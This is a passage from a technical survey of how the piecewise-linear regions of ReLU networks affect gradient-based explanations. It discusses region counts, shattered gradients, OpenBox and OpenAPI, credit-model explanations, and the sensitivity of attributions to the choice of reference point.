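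That holds for the directions tested, which were all at right angles to the gradients of the ten class scores. The linear function at the starting image predicts no change in any score along these directions. The restriction removes only ten of 784 dimensions, so the result is a fair guide to the effect of random noise. It gives little information about the direction in which the score changes fastest, which is the direction someone takes when acting on a gradient explanation.

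Zhang and Wu also measured the width of the regions by finding the largest ball that fits inside each one. Regions on the border between a test digit and the average image of another digit were usually narrower than the regions that held the test digits, most clearly with dropout. *Affine Geometry* found a similar pattern in a dataset of tumour measurements. During training, the number of boundaries decreased along line segments joining two cases of the same class and increased along segments joining cases of different classes. Neither work measured whether the gradient also jumps more at the boundaries between classes.

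A region boundary is not a decision boundary, however. Hanin and Rolnick had conjectured that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently. Zhang and Wu tested this by taking the region around each of 1,000 test images and searching it for the point with the highest probability of each class. Inside a region every class score is linear, so the search is a well-behaved optimisation problem with a reliable answer. The average number of classes that a network predicted somewhere within one region was as follows:

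| | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, learning rate 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, learning rate 0.0001 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, learning rate 0.001 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 2.9 |

With the smaller learning rate, the region around a typical digit in the plain network contained almost every class, which contradicts the conjecture. The two plain MNIST networks differ by only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to tell which kind of region a network has. The contradiction is weaker than the figure of 8.8 suggests, because the search targets extreme points, which nearly always lie on the edge of the region, and does not measure how much of the region each class occupies. Two points picked at random from the region might still usually share a class.

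These regions also extend much further than the distance to the nearest boundary would suggest, because a region can be extremely thin in some directions and stretch across much of the input space in others. In the plain network with 8.8 classes per region, the furthest point found was on average 23.8 away from the test image, while opposite corners of the whole pixel space are 56 apart.

The gradient of the score for "7" is the same throughout the region, including the parts where the network predicts "1", so an explanation based on this gradient can stay the same when the prediction changes. Within the region, the decision boundary lies where the linear functions for the two scores are equal, so these functions give its exact position.

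### How far the output bends between images

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, looked at larger changes to the image. They used two convolutional classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18, with images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. VGG8 is a plain network with eight layers. ResNet18 has eighteen layers and *skip connections*, which let a signal bypass a layer by adding the layer's input to its output. For each of 1,024 training images, they made eight copies shifted to different positions on a circle with a radius of four pixels, then joined each copy to the next with a straight line to form a closed path.

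They then found the regions along each path. From the current point $x$, travelling in direction $d$, unit $j$ switches after a distance of $-z_j(x)/(\nabla z_j\cdot d)$, if that number is positive. The smallest positive distance across all units gives the next boundary. The algorithm steps just past it, recomputes the distances and repeats, missing only regions shorter than about $10^{-6}$ along the path. An average path through VGG8 crossed about 78,000 regions.

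For the same paths they defined *absolute deviation*, which measures how far the network's output bends away from a straight line. For a segment from $x_0$ to $x_1$, with $d=x_1-x_0$ and $f_k$ the score of class $k$,

$$\text{deviation}_k=\lVert d\rVert\int_0^1\Big|\,f_k(x_0+td)-\big[(1-t)\,f_k(x_0)+t\,f_k(x_1)\big]\Big|\,dt .$$

The term in square brackets is the score the network would give if it were linear all the way from $x_0$ to $x_1$. The integral is the area between that straight line and the actual output. Because the output is linear between boundaries, the area consists of triangles and trapezoids, which the algorithm adds up exactly. Gamba and colleagues then combined the values for all classes into one number per path.

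On the segment from $(0.6,0)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$ in the loan-scoring network, the score stays at 0.6 until $x_2=0.4$ and then falls to $-0.2$. A straight line between the endpoints would pass through 0.2 at the midpoint, where the actual score is 0.6, so the area between the score and the line is a triangle with base 0.8 and height 0.4. This single boundary therefore produces a deviation of 0.16. If the score instead fell by the same total amount over a hundred pieces of equal length, with slopes alternating between $-0.99$ and $-1.01$, there would be 99 boundaries but a deviation of only about 0.00003.

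In trained networks, the number of regions a path crosses is only weakly related to how much the output bends along it. Across the 1,024 paths, the rank correlation between the number of regions and the deviation ranged from $-0.15$, for VGG8 trained normally on CIFAR-10, to 0.27, for ResNet18 trained on entirely random labels.

The number of regions also changed inconsistently when the training changed. When Gamba and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, deviation rose on every path in both networks, as expected of a network that has to memorise exceptions. The number of regions, however, fell on every path in VGG8 and rose on 95 percent of paths in ResNet18. Training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images lowered deviation on at least 98 percent of paths, but in ResNet18 it raised the number of regions on nearly all of them. The drop in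 deviation is unsurprising because the paths consist of shifts of the same kind, but the rise in the number of regions shows that a count can be misleading.

They also tested the effect of network size by training ResNet18s of eight widths on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent wrong labels. At a base width of 16 channels, the network was just large enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and its error on new images peaked. Wider networks still fitted every label, but their error on new images fell again, a pattern known as *double descent*. The number of regions increased with width throughout, while deviation peaked at a width of 16 and then declined. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same rise and fall in a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input.

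Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike as the network grows past the fitting threshold. This must come from the way wide networks train, because greater width alone would not explain it. By the rough calculation above, doubling the number of units halves the squared size of each change in the gradient but also doubles the number of boundaries on a path, so the two effects cancel.

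But low deviation does not guarantee similar gradients. Suppose that the score in the example fell by the same 0.8, but over linear pieces only 0.0001 long, with slopes alternating between $+49$ and $-51$. The deviation would be 0.002, an eightieth of the value for the single boundary, even though the slope would change sign at every boundary. Deviation also does not measure slopes at right angles to the path. Low deviation is therefore better evidence for explanations that average the gradient over a stretch of input space than for those that use the gradient at one point. Zhang and Wu's similarities are better evidence for the plain gradient, but they cover a much smaller neighbourhood.

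Small regression networks give further evidence that many regions are redundant. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) fitted a hilly function of two inputs with networks of five layers of 25 units, which had 6,717 regions on average. They then trained networks a fifth smaller to imitate the originals. The smaller networks had 4,321 regions and captured 99.94 percent of the function's variation, compared with 99.97 percent for the originals. Editing the original networks directly worked less well. Merging units with nearly proportional outputs, and treating units that were almost always on or almost always off as permanently so, removed about 16 percent of the regions, but the share of variation captured fell to 98.75 percent on average, mainly because of a few bad cases. Plate and colleagues did not compare gradients, so this is again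 evidence only about outputs.

### Shattered gradients in deep networks

An older result seems to point the other way. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained networks with a single input and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and $2$. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. Two inputs only 0.016 apart had practically unrelated gradients, so an explanation based on the gradient at one input would have been useless for the other.

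They explain this by counting routes through the network. A route contributes to the gradient only if every unit along it is on. With random weights, the contributions of different routes are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs equals the share of active routes that the inputs have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in every layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs, as if coin flips decided the states. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other. Over $L$ layers the share of common routes, and hence the correlation, is

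$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^L ,$$

which is less than 0.001 for ten layers.

A skip connection adds a route past each layer that is open for every input. In the simplest case this route counts as much as the routes through the units, so the share in common per layer rises to $\tfrac34$, the average of $1$ and $\tfrac12$, and the correlation becomes $(\tfrac34)^L$, which still shrinks exponentially. Combining skip connections with batch normalisation and multiplying each layer's contribution by a factor $\beta$ makes the correlation fall much more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$. For a network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta=0.1$ and of 0.1 with $\beta=1$, while for a plain network of that depth it is indistinguishable from zero.

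These figures do not describe neighbouring regions. Inputs in neighbouring regions agree on every unit except one, whereas the theorem concerns inputs that agree no more than chance would produce. The same counting also works for closer inputs. If a share $q$ of the units that are on in each layer stay on, the correlation is $q^L$ in a plain network and $\big(\tfrac{1+q}{2}\big)^L$ with simple skip connections:

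| Share of "on" units that stay on, per layer | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, plain | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 50 layers, plain | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 50 layers, skip connections | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

Zhang and Wu's networks belong in the first row. They had three hidden layers, and a shift of less than one grey level per pixel probably leaves most units as they were, so the counting predicts high similarity. In a plain network with 50 layers, a change that switches off one active unit in ten makes the two gradients almost unrelated.

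The table assumes random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues state that their analysis applies only before training. They expect training to reduce shattering, and the findings on trained networks are consistent with that, though Gamba and colleagues measured bending rather than correlation. Severe shattering also makes a network hard to train. In Balduzzi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a plain ReLU network with 198 layers was less accurate after training than a simple linear classifier. A plain network whose starting weights made it exactly linear trained about as well as one with skip connections. People are therefore unlikely to need explanations of the worst cases in the table, because such networks rarely become good classifiers.

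Balduzzi and colleagues found that, in an untrained plain network without batch normalisation, the units in deep layers were each on for nearly all inputs or for nearly none. Such units rarely switch, which keeps $q$ close to 1. With batch normalisation, most units were on for about half the inputs, so their states varied much more from one input to the next. This agrees with the slightly lower similarity that Zhang and Wu measured with batch normalisation. Gamba and colleagues' residual networks did not use batch normalisation, so their results are weaker evidence about ordinary residual networks, which normally do.

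### Smoother units and smoother explanations

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested how much the kink in the ReLU contributes to the graininess of gradient explanations in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained otherwise identical networks with the ReLU's corner rounded to different degrees, using CIFAR-10, images of clothing and larger photographs. For each network they measured the *expected frequency* of the gradient map, which is high when the values vary sharply from pixel to pixel. On average over ten random starts per setting, the expected frequency rose as the corner became sharper.

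Expected frequency measures how much the gradient varies between the pixels of one explanation, not how much the whole gradient varies between two images. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with a theorem that relies on neighbouring pixels having similar values, as they do in photographs. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that sharper kinks make gradients less stable, and it doesn't carry over to inputs such as the fields of a loan application.

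The experiment changed the model itself. A common alternative smooths only the explanation, for example by averaging the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. The resulting map describes a smoothed substitute for the model. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the term *explanation gap* for the difference in expected frequency between the model and this substitute. Someone who sees only the smoothed map can't tell whether it looks clean because the model's gradient is stable around the image or because the averaging has removed the variation.

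## OpenBox: reading off the exact linear function of a region

OpenBox reports the linear function that the network computes at an input, rather than a smoothed gradient map, along with the conditions under which that function applies. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, which requires explanations to be exact (mathematically equivalent to the network) and consistent (similar for similar inputs). OpenBox gives exact explanations everywhere inside a region but guarantees consistency only for inputs that share a region.

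### The method step by step

1. Run the network on the input and record the activation pattern.
2. Multiply out the masked weight matrices to get one linear function per class score. The network converts scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Within the region, the network is therefore an ordinary linear classifier, like logistic regression. Its coefficients explain the classification.
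3. Write one inequality for each hidden unit, $z_j(x)>0$ if the unit is on and $z_j(x)\le 0$ if it is off. Together these inequalities bound the region. Discard any that the others already imply.
4. Use the coefficients of the remaining inequalities to explain why the input belongs to this region.

OpenBox repeats this for every training input and stores one classifier for each new pattern. For a given network, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the number of features. If a later input has a new pattern, OpenBox adds a classifier for it.

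### What the experiments tested

Chu and colleagues used one synthetic task, with 20,000 points in a plane, and two tasks from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. The synthetic network had hidden layers of 4, 16 and 2 units. The image networks had hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and each was trained on 8,000 images.

| Task | Hidden units | On/off combinations | Patterns in use |
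|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 22 | $2^{22}$, about 4.2 million | 266 |
| Ankle boots or bags | 10 | $2^{10}=1{,}024$ | 78 |
| Coats or pullovers | 10 | $2^{10}=1{,}024$ | 23 |

Chu and colleagues attribute the low counts to correlations between units in successive layers. For the synthetic task, plane geometry explains most of the gap. Four lines cut a plane into at most 11 pieces, the next 16 units cut each piece into at most 137, and the last two cut each of those into at most 4. The network therefore can't have more than 6,028 regions, far fewer than the 4.2 million combinations.

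In a test of exactness on 600 test images per task, the OpenBox classifiers gave the same probabilities as the network on every image. LIME's linear fits differed somewhat from the network on boots and bags and greatly on coats and pullovers. Some of LIME's predictions fell outside the range from 0 to 1 because it fits a linear function to a probability. OpenBox's exact match follows from the algebra, so it shows that the code is correct but adds no evidence that the explanations are useful.

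OpenBox's consistency test compared the coefficients for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. The cosine similarity was exactly 1 for about half of the images, and LIME's was lower throughout. The other half had different explanations from their nearest neighbours, which is a weak result for networks with only ten hidden units. In a network with thousands of units, the nearest boundary is so close that two different images would hardly ever share a region. Their explanations might still be similar, as Zhang and Wu found over short distances, but that similarity would come from the network, and OpenBox does not guarantee it.

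Training can make more images share a region. Chu and colleagues also trained networks whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. In the boots and bags task, one region then held 7,988 of the 8,000 images, and in the coats and pullovers task, one region held 7,874 of the 8,000. Test accuracy barely changed. The boundary inequalities were short enough to read. In the first task, three of them marked off a region containing nine unusual ankle boots and no bags.

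Chu and colleagues interpret this as "divide and conquer", in which the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest. A simpler explanation may be that a single well-chosen linear function accounts for almost all of the network's accuracy. The main classifier for coats and pullovers was right on 89.4 percent of its 7,874 images. Even if it got the other 126 wrong, it would score 88 percent on the whole training set, compared with 84.7 percent for the paper's ordinary logistic regression. When a network is that close to linear, its explanations are easily consistent.

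The same networks were used to test whether the explanations identify influential pixels. Setting the most heavily weighted pixels to zero changed the predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME. But nearly all the images were in the same region, which made the region's linear function more likely to remain valid after a large change to an image.

### Two exact explanations that disagree

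At point $A$ in the loan-scoring network, OpenBox returns the function $x_1$ with the conditions $x_1>0$ and $x_1+x_2\le 1$. At $B$ it returns $2-x_1-2x_2$ with the conditions $x_1>0$ and $x_1+x_2>1$. Both explanations are exact, but the cosine similarity of their coefficient vectors is $-0.45$. An applicant therefore can't tell from an exact explanation alone whether to raise or lower $x_1$ by more than a tiny amount.

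The conditions are more useful here than the classifier's coefficients. At $A$, $x_1+x_2$ is 0.99, so the second condition shows a reviewer that the point is close to the boundary beyond which the explanation no longer holds. The coefficients of that condition, $(1,1)$, also give the direction in which the gradient will change, up to a factor that depends on the later layers. Besides the classifier, a reviewer needs the distance to the boundary and the direction and size of the change. OpenBox's inequalities give the distance and direction, although certifying a useful width takes further work. To find the size, OpenBox has to compute the classifier on the other side of the boundary.

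### Exact explanations from queries alone

OpenBox needs the network's weights, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep secret. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*. Their method, OpenAPI, uses only the probabilities that the model returns. Within a region, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is linear:

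$$\ln\frac{y_c(x)}{y_{c'}(x)}=D\cdot x+B .$$

With $d$ features, $D$ and $B$ contain $d+1$ unknowns. OpenAPI samples $d+1$ random points from a small box around the input and adds the input itself, which gives $d+2$ equations, one more than the number of unknowns. If all the points lie in one region, the equations are consistent and their solution is exact. If some point lies in a region with a different linear function, the equations are inconsistent with probability one, and OpenAPI halves the box and samples again.

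Suppose the loan score is the log-odds of approval. If we start at $A$ with a box of edge 1, halving the edge seven times guarantees that every sampled point satisfies $x_1+x_2<1$. The number of halvings therefore roughly indicates how narrow the region is.

OpenAPI needed 10 to 11 rounds on average on networks with 484 hidden units, trained on images of digits or clothing. By then it had halved the box nine or ten times, leaving edges of one or two thousandths of the pixel range, which is less than one grey level. No fixed box size would have been safe. In one comparison method, samples 0.0001 from the image still crossed into another region for 0.5 percent of the clothing images and 1 percent of the digits, while much smaller distances caused rounding errors.

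For a 784-pixel image, each round takes 785 queries and a full explanation takes more than 8,000. A provider could probably defeat the method by rounding the probabilities to a few decimal places, since the equations would then conflict even inside one region.

Cong and colleagues also found that OpenAPI's explanations were more consistent between nearest neighbours than those from gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Part of any such advantage can come from whether the gradient methods differentiate the class score or the class probability. Inside a region, the gradient of the score is constant, but the gradient of the probability varies because the softmax is nonlinear.

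### Credit models with almost one region per customer

Banks have an interest in exact explanations because regulators expect them to show that a model's behaviour makes sense. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), some of them researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, developed the Aletheia toolkit for this purpose in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. Like OpenBox, Aletheia extracts a linear function for every activation pattern in the training data. It also counts the cases in each region and tests how well each function predicts.

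Sudjianto and colleagues applied it to a public credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, with 35 features and about 7,900 training cases. A network with four layers of 40 units divided these cases among 7,423 regions. Of these regions, 98.2 percent contained either a single case or only cases with the same outcome. They consider the linear functions of such regions questionable and treat them as a sign of overfitting.

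Their concern is that although the coefficients describe the network exactly, one customer's outcome can't confirm the slope in 35 directions. Still, the network does not learn each function from that customer alone, because all regions share the same weights. In Aletheia, Sudjianto and colleagues applied the functions of the ten largest regions to the whole training set. Nine performed well, and many had similar coefficients. So an explanation can be approximately right far beyond the region where it is exact, although this test did not cover the single-customer regions.

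Aletheia can also merge neighbouring regions that have similar coefficients, absorb groups of fewer than about 30 cases and fit a new linear model to each remaining group. In the FICO data only one group remained, so the merged model amounted to an ordinary logistic regression. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models averaged an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the original networks. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) On a synthetic task with two concentric circles, however, merging lowered AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

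A merged model is a new model, so its coefficients explain the original network only where the two agree. If the merged model predicts as well as the network, the bank can avoid this problem by using it to make decisions. The bank can also start with a small network. In a case study on home loans, a network with two layers of five units each produced 62 regions, and only 14 contained just one case or just one outcome.

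### Every region in a chosen area

An explanation of one point leaves out the neighbouring regions, so a natural extension is to explain an area. *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (Dethise and Canini, 2024) does this with the kind of integer program that Serra and colleagues used to count regions. The user specifies an area with linear constraints, and the solver finds every activation pattern that occurs there. The method then returns each pattern's linear function and the exact region where it is valid. For the area with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5, it would return the functions at both $A$ and $B$ and the line separating their regions, so a reviewer would see the conflict.

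Their main example is Pensieve, a network that selects the quality of a video stream from 25 inputs. They varied two inputs, the measured connection speed and the seconds of video in the buffer, and fixed the other 23 at their averages. As it should, the selected quality never fell when conditions improved. But it jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second, and the network never selected the 1,200 setting. Only a complete search can prove that this gap exists, since sampling points could only suggest it. The proof holds only when the other 23 inputs are at their averages.

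In another test, they trained a network on a known formula that used different features in different quadrants. In several small regions, the network gave more weight to an irrelevant feature than to a relevant one. The explanations were exact, so these weights showed that the network had learned the formula imperfectly.

The examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes to solve. Dethise and Canini state that the method does not work for computer vision or language models, and there is no upper limit on how long the solver may take.

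### Fitting one line across several regions

LIME works with any model because it ignores regions, but its linear fit can then average over several of them. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) study the consequences with a simple function of six independent features, each uniform between $-1$ and $1$:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0,\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0.\end{cases}$$

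For an input with $x_6=-0.5$, only $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter the calculation. A linear fit over a small neighbourhood gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ coefficients of 1, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ coefficients of 0. A linear fit over the whole input space gives all four a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, which is wrong in both regions. Between these extremes, LIME's result depends on the width of the neighbourhood, and users rarely have a principled way to choose it. Amoukou and Brunel found that halving the width reversed the sign of 20 percent of the coefficients for a random forest on a German credit dataset.

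*Local Shapley values*, another popular attribution method, have a similar problem. They are computed by revealing the input's feature values one at a time in random order, while the unknown features vary as they do in the data. Each feature gets the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known. If $x_3$ comes before $x_6$, there is still a 50 percent chance that $x_3$ will matter, so the expected output changes by $x_3/2$. If $x_3$ comes after $x_6$, nothing changes. The two orders are equally likely, so $x_3$ gets $x_3/4$. By the same reasoning, $x_1$ gets $3x_1/4$. With $x_1=0.2$ and $x_3=0.8$, the irrelevant feature $x_3$ gets 0.20 and the relevant feature $x_1$ gets 0.15.

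Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen for any number of linear pieces if the regions are boxes and the features are independent. The regions of a ReLU network usually have slanted sides, like the line $x_1+x_2=1$, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. But the mechanism is the same, because computing Shapley values for a ReLU network also involves evaluating it in regions far from the input.

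Whether it is a mistake to credit $x_3$ depends on the question. Before $x_6$ was known, the value of $x_3$ was informative about the output. But while $x_6$ stays negative, changing $x_3$ doesn't help someone who wants to change this prediction.

Their remedy, R-LOCO, measures how much worse predictions become without each feature. It does this for every case and then groups cases with similar results. In the example, cases with $x_6\le0$ have average losses of $\tfrac13$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$ and $x_4$, while the other cases show the reverse. A new input goes to the nearest group and receives that group's average losses as its explanation. Over 50 runs on three synthetic models, the methods put the following shares of the truly relevant features at the top of their rankings:

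| | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Local Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

LIME's 0.53 on linear pieces is close to what a single fit across both regions would produce, because four equal coefficients make the ranking random. The Shapley score of 0.41 is harder to explain. Given the values derived above, exact Shapley values should find about 80 percent of the relevant features in this model, so the lower score probably reflects some other detail of the experiment. The theorem doesn't depend on this result, but R-LOCO's advantage may be smaller than the table shows.

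R-LOCO's guarantee requires each group to lie inside one true region, and the error grows with the share of cases outside that region. A model with two regions could plausibly meet this condition. In a network like the FICO one, which has nearly as many regions as customers, any group large enough to be useful would break it. The tests on real data used tree-based models rather than neural networks.

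Amoukou and Brunel also describe a case where the standard version fails. If the output is $x_2$ when $x_1\geq 0$ and $-x_2$ otherwise, leaving out a feature has an effect of the same size in both regions, so the method can't tell them apart. They suggest adding signed differences to the data used for grouping. The published importance scores would still have no sign, so a loan applicant would learn that $x_2$ mattered but not whether to raise or lower it.

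## Changing the reference point: the constant-shift experiment and exact integrated gradients

OpenBox returns a region's complete linear function, $w\cdot x+b$. An attribution has only one number per feature, and the constant $b$ belongs to no feature. At $B$ in the loan-scoring network, gradient times input gives $(-0.60,-0.82)$, which sums to $-1.42$, but the output is 0.58. The difference is $b=2$, which is the bias of unit $h_2$, $-1$, multiplied by the unit's output weight, $-2$. At $A$ that unit is off, $b$ is zero, and gradient times input sums to the output.

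A reference point $x'$ is one way to deal with the constant. If $x$ and $x'$ lie in the same region, then

$$f(x)-f(x')=w\cdot(x-x'),$$

and $b$ cancels. The attributions then explain the difference between two outputs instead of a single output. But they also depend on $x'$, and two reasonable choices of $x'$ can disagree about which feature matters.

### Two networks with identical predictions

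Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, exposed this dependence by changing only how the images are encoded. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A second network takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is $-1$ and white is 0. If $m$ is the constant added to the input, replacing each first-layer bias $b$ with $b-w\cdot m$ cancels the shift:

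$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b .$$

All later computations are then the same. The two networks have the same weights, and they give the same gradients and predictions for every image. Both have an accuracy of 98.3 percent.

Kindermans and colleagues compared the explanations of the two networks, first with this uniform shift and then with a shift in the shape of a checkered pattern:

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift |
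|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same map | same map |
| Gradient times input | different | different |
| Integrated gradients from zero | different | different |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | same map | different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | different | different |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, using zero as the reference point for each unit. PatternAttribution works in a similar way but computes its reference point from how the inputs vary together in the data, so a constant shift doesn't affect it. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the image, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

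Gradient times input fails because it multiplies each slope by the pixel value, so pixels with the value zero get no attribution. These are the black background pixels in the first network's input and the white pixels in the brightest strokes of the digit in the second's.

A black reference image, with every pixel at the lowest value in the dataset, gives the same attributions after a uniform shift because it moves with the data. Its pixels go from 0 to $-1$, every image pixel also drops by 1, and the differences $x_i-x'_i$ stay the same. A patterned shift does change the attributions. Suppose the pattern adds 1 to the pixels in some squares and nothing elsewhere. The lowest value in the dataset is still 0, so the reference is still 0 everywhere, but a blank background pixel inside a square now differs from it by 1 and receives an attribution. The squares appear in the map even though they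 don't affect the network's output. The reference would also have to contain the pattern to give the original map.

In the loan network, the effect is large enough to flip the sign of both attributions. Suppose the bank starts subtracting 1 from both numbers on the form and adjusts the biases so that every applicant keeps the same score. The input at $B$ becomes $(-0.40,-0.59)$ and the gradient stays $(-1,-2)$, so gradient times input changes from $(-0.60,-0.82)$ to $(0.40,1.18)$.

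Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift to make gradient times input produce a chosen picture, a hand-drawn cat, for a particular digit. To give pixel $i$ the attribution $s_i$, the shift must bring its value to $s_i/w_i$, where $w_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to that pixel. This works wherever the slope isn't zero, and the adjusted biases keep the prediction the same. Someone who controls both the preprocessing and the first layer could therefore choose the attribution map a reviewer sees.

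The experiment is a fair criticism of methods that use zero as an unstated reference point, but it does not show that the plain gradient is the most reliable method. The gradient passes because a constant shift does not change slopes. If the bank switched a field from dollars to thousands of dollars, the slope would grow a thousandfold, whereas gradient times input would stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, which removes constant shifts, but they warn that this does not guarantee reliable attributions under other transformations.

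### Why the features cannot absorb the constant

An attribution could avoid a reference point by depending only on the region's $w$ and $b$, as the gradient does, so that it stays the same throughout the region. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this property *weak dependence* and prove that no per-feature attribution can, in general, satisfy both it and completeness.

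The conflict is easy to see for the usual kind of completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the output. $B$ and the point $(1,1)$ lie in the same region, so they would have to receive the same attributions, but these can't add up to both of their outputs, 0.58 and $-1$. The theorem covers a much looser kind of completeness, which only requires that some fixed formula recover the output from the attributions and the input. The gradient meets this condition for linear functions without a constant, because multiplying it by the input gives the output.

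The proof is by counting. With $D$ features, a region's linear function has $D+1$ parameters, the $D$ slopes and the constant, but an attribution has only $D$ numbers. If the attributions vary continuously with the parameters, two different linear functions must therefore have the same attributions. (Without continuity, $D+1$ numbers could be encoded in $D$.) These two functions give different outputs almost everywhere in the region, so no formula can recover both outputs from the shared attributions and the input. In the loan network, for example, the gradient would still be $(-1,-2)$ if $b$ were 5 instead of 2.

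Srinivas and Fleuret extend the proof to completeness relative to a reference point and list the exceptions. The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, if it has only one linear piece, or if the input and the reference point lie in the same region.

Integrated gradients are complete, so they can't have weak dependence. The following inputs lie in the same region of the loan network, with the gradient $(-1,-2)$:

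| Input | Output | Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.60,\,0.41)$ | 0.58 | $(0.588,\,-0.008)$ |
| $(1,\,1)$ | $-1$ | $(0,\,-1)$ |
| $(2,\,2)$ | $-4$ | $(-1,\,-3)$ |

The attribution of $x_1$ goes from clearly positive to clearly negative while the slope stays at $-1$. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example, in which two features swap ranks within a region.

Their solution is to credit the biases as well as the features. For a ReLU network with biases $b_j$,

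$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

At $B$ this *full-gradient* attributes $-0.60$ to $x_1$, $-0.82$ to $x_2$ and $+2$ to the bias of $h_2$, which add up to 0.58. The method needs no reference point, but it can attribute output to parts of the network that an applicant can't change. For the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, it attributes the entire output to the constant 1, while integrated gradients from zero attribute it all to $x$.

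For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the bias terms into a single map over the pixels, which again can't have both properties. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels ranked lowest by this map changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by the other methods they tested. The map worked poorly for choosing which pixels to erase to turn an "8" into a "3", because it discards the signs.

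### Integrated gradients as a sum over regions

Because the gradient is constant within a region, the integral in integrated gradients becomes a sum over the regions that the line from $x'$ to $x$ crosses:

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\sum_{r}\ell_r\,w^{(r)}_i .$$

Here $w^{(r)}$ is the gradient in region $r$, and $\ell_r$ is the fraction of the line that lies in that region. With $(0,0)$ as the reference point, the attribution for $B$ is $(0.588,-0.008)$, because the first 99 percent of the line lies in $A$'s region.

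A line from $(1,1)$ to $B$ never leaves $B$'s region. The sum has one term, and

$$\phi_1=(-0.40)(-1)=0.40,\qquad \phi_2=(-0.59)(-2)=1.18 .$$

Both results are complete. The values from $(0,0)$ add up to 0.58, and those from $(1,1)$ add up to 1.58 because the output at $(1,1)$ is $-1$. $x_1$ accounts for the whole difference from $(0,0)$ and $x_2$ for almost nothing, but $x_2$ accounts for about three quarters of the difference from $(1,1)$. The values from $(1,1)$ are $(0.40,1.18)$, which gradient times input also gave after the bank subtracted 1 from both fields, because the subtraction moved that method's implicit reference point to $(1,1)$.

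At $A$, integrated gradients from $(1,1)$ give $(0.39,1.21)$, close to the result at $B$. Averaging the gradients therefore removes the conflict between the two neighbouring applicants' explanations under either reference point, but the attributions depend heavily on which reference point the bank uses.

### Finding every crossing

Most software approximates the sum by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured the resulting error with ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every point where a line crosses a region boundary.

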